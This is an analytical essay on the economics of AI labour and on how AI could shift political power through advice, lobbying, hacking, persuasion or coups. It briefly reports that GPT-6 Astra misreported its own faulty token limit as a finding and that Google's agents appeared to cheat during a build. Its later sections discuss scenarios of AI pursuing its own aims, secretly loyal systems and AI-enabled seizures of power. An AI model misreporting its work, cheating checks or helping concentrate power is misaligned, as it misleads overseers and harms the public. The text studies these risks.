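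*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. Assuming these are H100-equivalents, they could match 1.7 billion full-time workers if an hour of labour takes 0.5 H100-hours, but only 17 million if it takes 50.

A capability that starts at 50 H100-hours could therefore be limited first by price and then by the supply of chips. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute it needs threefold a year, close to the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, while the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and rental prices stay the same. The AI worker would become cheaper than the $100 person after about one year. The chips could match all one billion knowledge workers only after about 3.2 years, or 3.5 if half the chips were in use for other things. For more than two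 years, AI would be cheaper than people, but there would be too few chips for every employer to use it.

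## What firms and labour markets show

An AI system can cost less per task than a worker and still be a poor investment, because a firm has to pay to set it up before it saves anything. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to account for this. Many earlier studies had asked only which tasks AI might be able to do. Svanberg and colleagues looked at tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that firms could automate only part of this work for less than they paid people to do it.

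### Set-up costs and scale

Suppose inspecting parts by eye takes up a tenth of the time of factory workers who each earn $50,000 a year. Automating the inspection would save $5,000 per worker. The system costs $100,000 a year to develop and maintain, however many workers there are, plus $500 per worker to run. With *N* workers, automation saves money if

*N* × ($5,000 − $500) > $100,000

so the factory needs at least 23 of them. If running the system cost nothing, the break-even point would fall only from about 22 workers to 20. If development cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, three workers would be enough. The rapid fall in token prices therefore does little for a small firm whose main expense is adapting a system to its own work.

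A supplier can avoid this problem by selling the same system to many firms. If 1,000 factories share the development cost, each pays $100, and even a factory with one inspector would save money, ignoring the supplier's profit and the cost of installation.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the original model and has four of the same authors. In the new model, a firm can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It chooses how accurate to make the system, and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Many firms would therefore do best to settle for a fairly accurate system and have workers handle the cases it can't.

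Li and colleagues estimate how much time such a system saves by measuring how much uncertainty it leaves for the worker. A worker who sorts parts into eight equally common types resolves log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty per part. If the system narrows the choice to two equally likely types, only one bit remains. If decision time is proportional to uncertainty, the system cuts decision time by two-thirds.

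Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work had to be. At the level of single firms, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for vision-exposed tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation. The share of pay worth automating rose sharply when one system could serve every firm with the same task, and those systems usually automated most of the task.

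The 11% is a share of the pay for one kind of task, so it is weak evidence of how much of the whole economy AI could automate. Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once language models are included. They also argue that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, which may be too strong. Suppose near-perfect accuracy costs $1 million and would save another $50,000 of labour. That isn't worth paying for today, but it would be if the cost fell more than 20-fold. Diminishing returns make the last gains in accuracy the most expensive at any given date, but those gains can still get cheaper over time.

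### How models do on real jobs

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather background information and use software tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI marks the results against the requirements it sets for human work, and considers a task fit to automate only if a model meets all of them.

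In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short in the November test, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take a person longest, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who relied on the report would have been misled, and finding the mistake takes someone who understands the experiment. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment.

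The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay around 65% while AI takes over more of the job. In an earlier trial, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task.

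Freelance projects are a more direct test of whether AI can replace a person, because the client usually judges only the finished product. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. At its launch in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that a panel of 40 judges decided what a reasonable client would accept. The newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the two leading models.

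The success rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but it is still too low for most clients to save money. Trying the AI first saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than 16.1% of the freelancer's fee, or about $80 on a $500 project. Even if the AI were free, a client whose time is worth $60 an hour would use up that saving after 80 minutes of checking. The calculation assumes that failed work is worthless, although a freelancer might be able to finish some of it for a lower fee.

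The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks on which failure also matters more than price. The cost per task ranged from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 led the ranking but fully solved only 3% of the tasks, which works out to over $1,000 per fully solved task. The better models' mistakes were also harder to notice, because these models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would find only by comparing several documents.

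Newer models may have improved these figures. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a test of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2 and at about a sixth of the cost, according to IBTimes UK. If so, each passing assignment cost less than a twelfth as much. In a separate test on spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it failed at least once on more than a third of them. This kind of score is more useful than a simple pass rate to an employer who wants to stop checking every answer.

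Price still affects which model a firm chooses. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that for many tasks, Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for. The paper's benchmark therefore focuses on fields where a better answer may be worth a great deal, such as chip design, trading and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. If this is right, a few industries will account for much of the use of the most expensive models, while other firms use cheaper ones.

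### How many firms and workers use AI

About 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from about 18% in November 2025, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach half in nearly five years, but new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether it has automated a department or only drafts letters with a chatbot.

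Large firms have gone further in adopting AI, as expected from the cost model. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. More firms could be using agents without gaining much from them, or the gains may take longer than a year to show up in their accounts.

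In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), workers most often used AI on the job to search for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each). Fewer used it for coding, customer support or logistics. About a third of those who used AI at work said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks. If that means one or two hours a week, the saving is 2.5 to 5% of a 40-hour week, which is useful but far from enough to replace a worker.

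Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) looked more directly at substitution. The survey asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common work tasks, and 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. The most common example was data analysis, which 7.1% of respondents mentioned. This is evidence that AI is replacing some human work, but those colleagues may have moved to other work.

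AI usually did only part of the task. Even among workers who design software, who relied on it most, only 10% said it did all or nearly all of that work. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI helped with a part and on 53% of those where it did most or all. About one task in six took longer than before. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor changes at most, but only 6% with no changes, so somebody was usually still reading and correcting the result.

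| Survey | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, firms | American firms | 18% used AI in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 |
| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | 40% scaling up agents, 27% a year earlier |
| Ramp | American firms that use its cards and software | 43.8% paid Anthropic in August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Employed American adults | 20% had given AI a task that people used to do |

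The Ramp figure is twice the Census figure, probably because firms that use Ramp's software are more inclined to buy other new software. The Census figure better represents American business as a whole.

Supervising AI takes up some of the time it saves. Boston 25 News' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* describes an October 2026 survey by Founder Reports, a business publication. Among 1,856 regular users who had trained an employee, 60% said that training and checking AI took at least as much effort. Nearly a third of all respondents spent three hours or more a week on it. The article also cites a 2025 study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in which implementing and overseeing AI made up 59% of the new tasks that chatbots created for workers. Much of the effort may come at the beginning, when a firm has to write down what its staff know.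 If so, it is another fixed cost, which matters less to a firm that uses the system for years.

### More code, but not as many more products

AI has changed daily work most in software. At one firm, He and colleagues found that pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit for review, doubled. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

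One explanation is that writing code is only part of making a product. Suppose a release requires coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it, and only the coding gets faster. If coding takes up a share *c* of the total time and becomes 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), the number of releases is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *c* is about 0.36. With that share, even instant and free coding would raise the number of releases by only 56%. To raise it further, firms would have to speed up the rest of the work too, with AI or by reorganising it.

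Programmers may split their work into smaller changes when an AI system writes the code, which raises the number of changes without adding anything for users. Some of the extra code may also go into internal tools or repairs that are never released. But the gap between 180% and 30% is large enough to make counts of code a poor measure of economic output. Downloads have not risen to match, which suggests that even counts of releases may overstate the benefit.

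### Young workers and graduates

Some of the clearest signs that AI affects employment are among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University estimated in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI has reduced employment in general; the title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

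It is harder to establish that AI caused the gap. The most exposed jobs include many in software, where companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then cut back as interest rates rose. When firms stop hiring for any reason, young people suffer first, because older workers already have jobs. A comparison of more and less exposed occupations will count some of this as an effect of AI unless it accounts for differences between industries.

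AI could also reduce hiring before it can do the work. In April 2025 the head of the software company Shopify told managers to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more staff. Under such a rule, managers may leave a job unfilled because they expect AI to improve, and if it doesn't, the firm will have to start hiring again. A fall in vacancies is therefore weaker evidence of automation than steady output from fewer workers.

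Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% in June 2026, up from 4.2% four years earlier, according to Boston 25 News. The rise is fairly small, and some of it would probably have happened without AI, because 2022 was an unusually good year to look for work. Unemployment could still have risen sharply in a few occupations. If it rose by ten points among a tenth of graduates and stayed the same for the others, the overall rate would rise by one point.

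Figures for the whole economy show little disruption. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in a spring 2026 essay that American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was about average, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. This is compatible with the Stanford estimate, since an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners. It is harder to reconcile with the shorter timelines in Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could replace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

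Exposure to AI does not have to reduce employment. Li and colleagues cite Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that firms wanted less labour when AI could do more of their workers' tasks on average, but could want more when the exposed tasks were concentrated in a few areas, because workers moved to their other tasks. An accountant who no longer has to enter receipts can take on more clients, but not if AI can also advise those clients.

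### Why organisations might slow automation

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the labour market slowly, however fast the models improve. Someone first has to turn a new capability into a product that works reliably. Firms then have to reorganise their work around it, and in many industries they also have to satisfy regulators. Each step takes time, and paying for more model use doesn't speed it up. They therefore think rapid, widespread job losses are unlikely.

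They and three colleagues examined a demonstration from May 2026 that shows how far a capability can be from a product. Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it had taken to write. Google also reported that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so its staff added safeguards and started again. The $916.92 therefore leaves out an unknown amount of skilled labour. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, and there are many public examples to copy, so the price is a poor guide to what a new piece of commercial software would cost.

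Those who expect faster change reply that the argument applies to AI as a tool, and that an AI able to replace a whole worker would avoid much of the delay. Firms have had to redesign their work around today's systems because these do only parts of a job. A system that could do the entire job remotely would read the same documents as a new employee, attend the same online meetings and answer to the same manager. Firms already know how to hire people, including contractors they have never met. A company that was slow to adopt such a system could also lose business to a new one that had never employed people for the work.

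Epoch AI began automating its chart-making soon after a model could usually produce an acceptable chart without help, which gives this reply some support. But Epoch AI is an AI research organisation, a bad chart does little harm, and nobody needs a licence to make one. A hospital that wanted to replace a radiologist with a more accurate AI system would still have to settle who was liable for a missed tumour.

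The reply also depends on systems that can do whole jobs, and no system in the November test met the standard for Epoch AI's own work. Such a system would probably spread first in freelance projects, because clients can replace one supplier with another without changing much else. The 16.1% success rate in July suggests that the models' ability was still the main obstacle there. If the rate approached 100% and clients still hired people at much higher prices, that would be good evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan. A rapid move to AI would support their critics, at least for work that people already buy this way, although a chip shortage could slow that move too.

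Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for misuse. An attacker breaking into a computer network doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator, so attackers can use a capability to do harm long before most firms find a use for it.

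## How much political influence a few systems could give

Political leaders, like attackers, could gain from AI long before most employers do. Automating many jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the people who do them, but a leader who wants better advice doesn't have to wait for that or reorganise an industry. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI could therefore change who holds power before it noticeably speeds up economic growth. He imagines a single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run and is the "power behind the throne" of a political faction.

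In steps, the argument is:

1. New capabilities appear first in systems that are expensive to run, so at first there are few copies.
2. To automate a tenth of the world's knowledge work, AI has to do the work of about 100 million people, at a lower cost than theirs.
3. Some political gains depend on a few decisions, such as when to call an election or whom to take as an ally, or on an advantage that only has to last a few months.
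4. A better decision of this kind can be worth far more than the salary of the person who would otherwise have advised on it.
5. A system can therefore be worth its price in politics while it is still too expensive or too scarce for most jobs.

A system that costs $1 million a day would have to do the work of 1,250 people working eight-hour days at $100 an hour to pay for itself as labour. But for a faction competing to control a government that spends $1 trillion a year, running the system for a year would cost less than 0.04% of that spending.

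The argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that AI will be good at politics by the time it is good at ordinary work. Political skill is hard to train because nobody can rerun an election to test the advice, and models have so far been weaker at work that calls for judgment. Kokotajlo presents political skill arriving early as one possibility among several, and accepts that growth could come first.

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. This supports his claim that power can shift long before output does. It is weaker evidence that a few AI systems would be enough to shift power, because the European powers relied on fleets, ports and forts, which took many people to build and run. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily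 on such analogies.

According to Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed and still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier inventions. The slow adoption described in the previous section counts against this so far, although a system that could do whole jobs might spread faster.

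The time between political use and broad automation also depends on how fast prices fall. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That cost would reach $100 in 1.8 years if it fell 13-fold a year, or in 2.9 years if it fell fivefold a year. An advantage over political rivals might end much sooner, because rivals can rent the same system or use one that catches up within six to eight months. The gap between political use and broad automation might hardly exist if Amodei is right that developers will be able to run millions of copies from the start. It would be longest in Ord's case, where heavy use of inference makes the early copies few and expensive.

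### How much work each route takes

Political influence can come from advising leaders, lobbying, hacking, persuading the public or replacing a government's staff. The table compares how much work each of these might take in a year. The examples are invented and assume that AI can do the work. The last two columns show how many H100-equivalent chips would have to run all year, at the two rates used earlier. At the higher rate, the world's chips could support at most 400,000 AI workers.

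| Route | Example | Hours of work | Chips at 0.5 H100-hours | Chips at 50 H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | 20 copies running nonstop | 175,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lobbying and drafting | 120 hours of preparation for each of 500 legislators | 60,000 | 3 | 340 |
| Cyber operations | 1,000 network attacks of 20 hours each | 20,000 | 1 | 110 |
| Mass persuasion | 1 million conversations of 14 minutes | 233,000 | 13 | 1,300 |
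| Replacing government staff | 2 million employees | 4 billion | 230,000 | 23 million |

Even at the higher rate, advice, lobbying, hacking and persuasion would together need fewer than 3,000 chips, which would cost about $144 million a year at Amazon's October price. Replacing the staff would need more chips than the world had bought by the end of 2025, at a cost of about $1.2 trillion. These figures support the claim that some kinds of influence need far less AI than broad automation does, but they don't show the same for running a state without people.

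A leader could use an AI system's strategic advice to predict how opponents will react, prepare for negotiations or find weaknesses in a rival coalition. More copies of the system might help by checking each other's work, but the leader has only a small number of decisions to make. The difficulty is knowing whether to trust the advice, because a leader who can't tell a brilliant plan from one that only sounds plausible may ignore the system or make a mistake by following it.

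Lobbying takes little work because there are few legislators. An organisation could prepare a separate brief for each legislator on how a bill would affect their voters, and draft amendments. Existing models can help with such documents, so a lobbyist may not need the most expensive system. Sometimes preventing change may be enough. Kokotajlo describes an AI system with its own aims that only has to persuade officials to ignore a small group of safety advocates, which respected people are already telling them to do.

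Cyber operations could give a government or party its opponents' private messages, or disrupt an institution at an important moment. The 20 hours in the table matches the UK AI Security Institute's main simulated attack. But real targets have defenders, and even a successful intrusion has no political benefit unless somebody can use what it obtains.

The number of chips needed for persuasion also depends on timing. If a campaign held all one million conversations in the last week before a vote, it would need about 69,000 chips that week at the higher rate. A large cloud company could still supply them, but a small party might not be able to book them.

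### When only a few people have access

Most people couldn't afford a system that costs a million dollars a day, but a large company, a rich government or a billionaire could. If the developer refuses to sell access, even they can't use it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats this kind of exclusive access as a danger in itself. In the paper's scenario, only a few senior people in an AI company or a government can use systems that far surpass humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They use these systems to increase their power step by step until they can seize control of the state.

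A temporary lead could have lasting effects in such a scenario if its holders use it to win something that remains after rivals catch up, such as an appointment, a military contract or a change in the law. Price matters less here because even a cheap model gives an advantage while access is restricted, as it already is for the strongest cyber models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several institutions have access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier.

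They describe two other dangers. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, or a developer could sell an army systems that are secretly loyal to the developer. Both depend on AI doing much of the state's work, so they would probably come later than a few people misusing a few systems.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that if both sides in a political contest rely on the best AI, the companies that build it could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They could do this even if every customer had equal access.

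*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI companies might turn market power into political power. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign competitors give the companies special legal treatment, and the companies take over more and more of the economy. Eventually they can punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to essential software. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, and whether it happens depends partly on how cheaply competitors can catch up with the best models. This mechanism differs from a few systems advising a leader because it requires much of the economy to depend on AI already.

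In Carvalho's scenario, political power becomes more concentrated but growth doesn't take off, and output may even shrink. If that is possible, growth figures would be a poor warning of political danger, as Kokotajlo argues. But these are all scenarios, and the best direct evidence on any of the routes, from the persuasion experiments, covers only part of what they assume.

### What the persuasion experiments found

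*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports experiments in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations shifted ratings by an average of 9.4 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, and the most persuasive combination of methods shifted them by an estimated 15.9 points.

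A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 British participants, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 on top of their pay. Another group was made up of professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

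| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | Lead of unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the improvement in the debaters' own results was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

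In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The effects on political attitudes mostly disappeared. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

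These results show that AI can outperform skilled strangers in a text conversation that people have agreed to have, but not that it can change a minister's mind. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less), and legislators often know a bill's subject well. They also listen to colleagues and advisers they have known for years, whereas the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to the participants.

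Another 2025 study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, provides more direct evidence about elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that AI conversations can shift voters' preferences. But people who state a new preference in a survey may not vote that way, and they may hear the other side's case many times before polling day.

### Whether persuasion needs an expensive model

The 2025 experiments suggest that larger models are more persuasive, but that later training can matter more than size. This matters because a few rich organisations might control mass persuasion for a while if only the largest models were persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer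 would need about 160 times as much training compute to get the same gain from size alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger.

A small open-weight model could match a frontier one at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. They then had Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

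This result was more expensive than it looks, because the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o and the small model had to write about 12 times as much text as its audience saw. But models about as capable as GPT-4o have since become much cheaper, so the cost would probably not hold back a determined campaign for long.

A simple instruction to use facts and evidence raised a model's persuasive effect by 27% compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found two models with 32 billion parameters among the best at changing another AI model's opinion, but this is weak evidence that they would persuade people.

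The 2026 results suggest why an expensive model may be unnecessary. When the AI could write freely, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Cheap models can also write long replies quickly. But the experiments used only models at or near the frontier, so a cheap model might write as much but make less convincing claims.

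Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants largely couldn't tell when the model was wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. Telling a model to invent information didn't seem to make it more persuasive. A campaign that wants the most persuasive model may therefore get a less accurate one, even if it never asks for inaccurate claims.

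The experiments weaken the claim that influence through mass persuasion depends on a few costly systems. Better models could still be worth paying for in a close contest. On the 2025 estimate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would add about 3.2 points, which might decide the outcome if both sides were reaching the same people.

### The cost of a million conversations

The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments on political attitudes had six turns. At 294 words each, and about four tokens for every three words, the AI's six replies come to roughly 2,400 output tokens. The model also has to reread the conversation before each reply. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 40 tokens for each message from the other person, it reads

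6 × 1,000 + 40 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) + 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 5) = 12,840

input tokens. The lengths of the instructions and of the person's messages are assumptions. The table gives the cost at list prices, without any discount for stored text.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Cost of a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 | $199,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50, $15 | $68,000 |
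| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2, $10 | $50,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $2,500 |

GPT-5.4 was one of the models in the experiments. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the bill at the highest prices would rise to about $680,000. The job would still take very little computing. Without the reasoning, a million conversations involve about 15 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's models handled in a day in 2025.

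AI is already cheaper than people for mass persuasion. The ordinary persuaders earned £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation with one cost £2.80, while the best models cost about 20 cents per conversation.

Getting people to take part costs much more than running the model. Participants in the experiments earned about £12 an hour, so a million 14-minute conversations at that rate would cost around £2.8 million before recruitment costs. A real campaign would have to get people's attention another way, such as through advertisements or text messages.

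Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 people in total. In one, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that American state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 57% of the chatbot's effect on a broader measure of support remained after five weeks. In the other experiment, which covered three issues, a newer model did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

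Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. If 13% of participants are persuaded, a million conversations would persuade 130,000 people at a total cost of $6.2 to $9.6 million. At today's highest token prices, the models would account for about $1.50 per persuaded voter. Campaigns would spend nearly all the rest on reaching people, so cheaper models would barely reduce the total cost.

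A very expensive system would be a poor choice for persuading voters. If each conversation cost 100 times as much, or $20, the model alone would cost about $150 per persuaded voter, more than the $100 for conventional campaigning. On these figures, AI keeps its advantage only while a conversation costs less than about $3 to $7, unless the more expensive system is much more persuasive. An organisation with a few expensive copies would do better to use them on a small number of important people.

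These estimates may understate AI's effect on the people it reaches. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. It wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about a sixth as many as the AI in the 2026 experiments. In the 2025 experiments, a similar canvassing approach worked less well than telling a model to be persuasive. But outside a paid survey, more people might give up on long messages full of facts, so more persuasive conversations could be harder to achieve.

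### Attention, rivals and obedience

Limited attention is probably the strongest objection to fears of mass persuasion. Most people don't want to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues found that conventional methods were much easier to scale, even though AI was cheaper per persuaded voter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a mediocre message that reaches millions can have more effect than an excellent one that few people see.

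The objection applies less to companies whose chatbots people already use, because they wouldn't have to buy people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and these conversations can shift their views. A developer that tried to influence them would risk discovery, however, since researchers can ask a public model the same political questions and publish what they find.

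Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects whatever the message or setting. AI conversations had larger effects on attitudes in surveys, but these effects fade quickly, so a campaign would have to hold the conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them. It is unknown whether repetition sustains the effect. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, which could eventually provide better evidence than paid surveys.

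So far there is little sign that people stop listening once they know a machine wrote the message. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot present itself as a person to some participants and as an AI to others, and the immediate effects were the same.

Rivals with similar systems could cancel out much of the advantage. Frontier models cost about $200,000 per million conversations, so both main parties in a large country could pay for them, and small models with the right training may soon be enough. A small charity might gain more than a rich party, which can already afford professional persuaders. The advantage would last longer if only one side had access. A developer's unreleased model might be six months ahead of anything its opponents can use, which is longer than many election campaigns. That lead could matter a good deal in strategy or cyber operations, where the best model may have a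 larger advantage than in persuasion.

Finally, people have to carry out most political decisions. A leader with perfect advice still depends on officials to apply a new rule, police to enforce it and courts to allow it, and any of them can delay or refuse. Amodei argues that controlling events doesn't always require being there in person, because people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. That explains how an AI system could give instructions or hire contractors, but not why soldiers or judges would obey an order they thought illegal.

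A leader could try to replace people who might refuse orders with AI, but replacing a whole government would take as many copies as automating any other large workforce. Replacing only the people best placed to refuse would take fewer. If AI needed 50 H100-hours to do an hour of work, matching the hours of 5,000 such people would take about 57,000 chips and cost roughly $3 billion a year. A rich state could afford that while AI was still too expensive for most employers. But the systems would have to be reliable enough to run the offices they took over, and many of the people who could stop a coup are armed and do physical work, so replacing them would also require robots.
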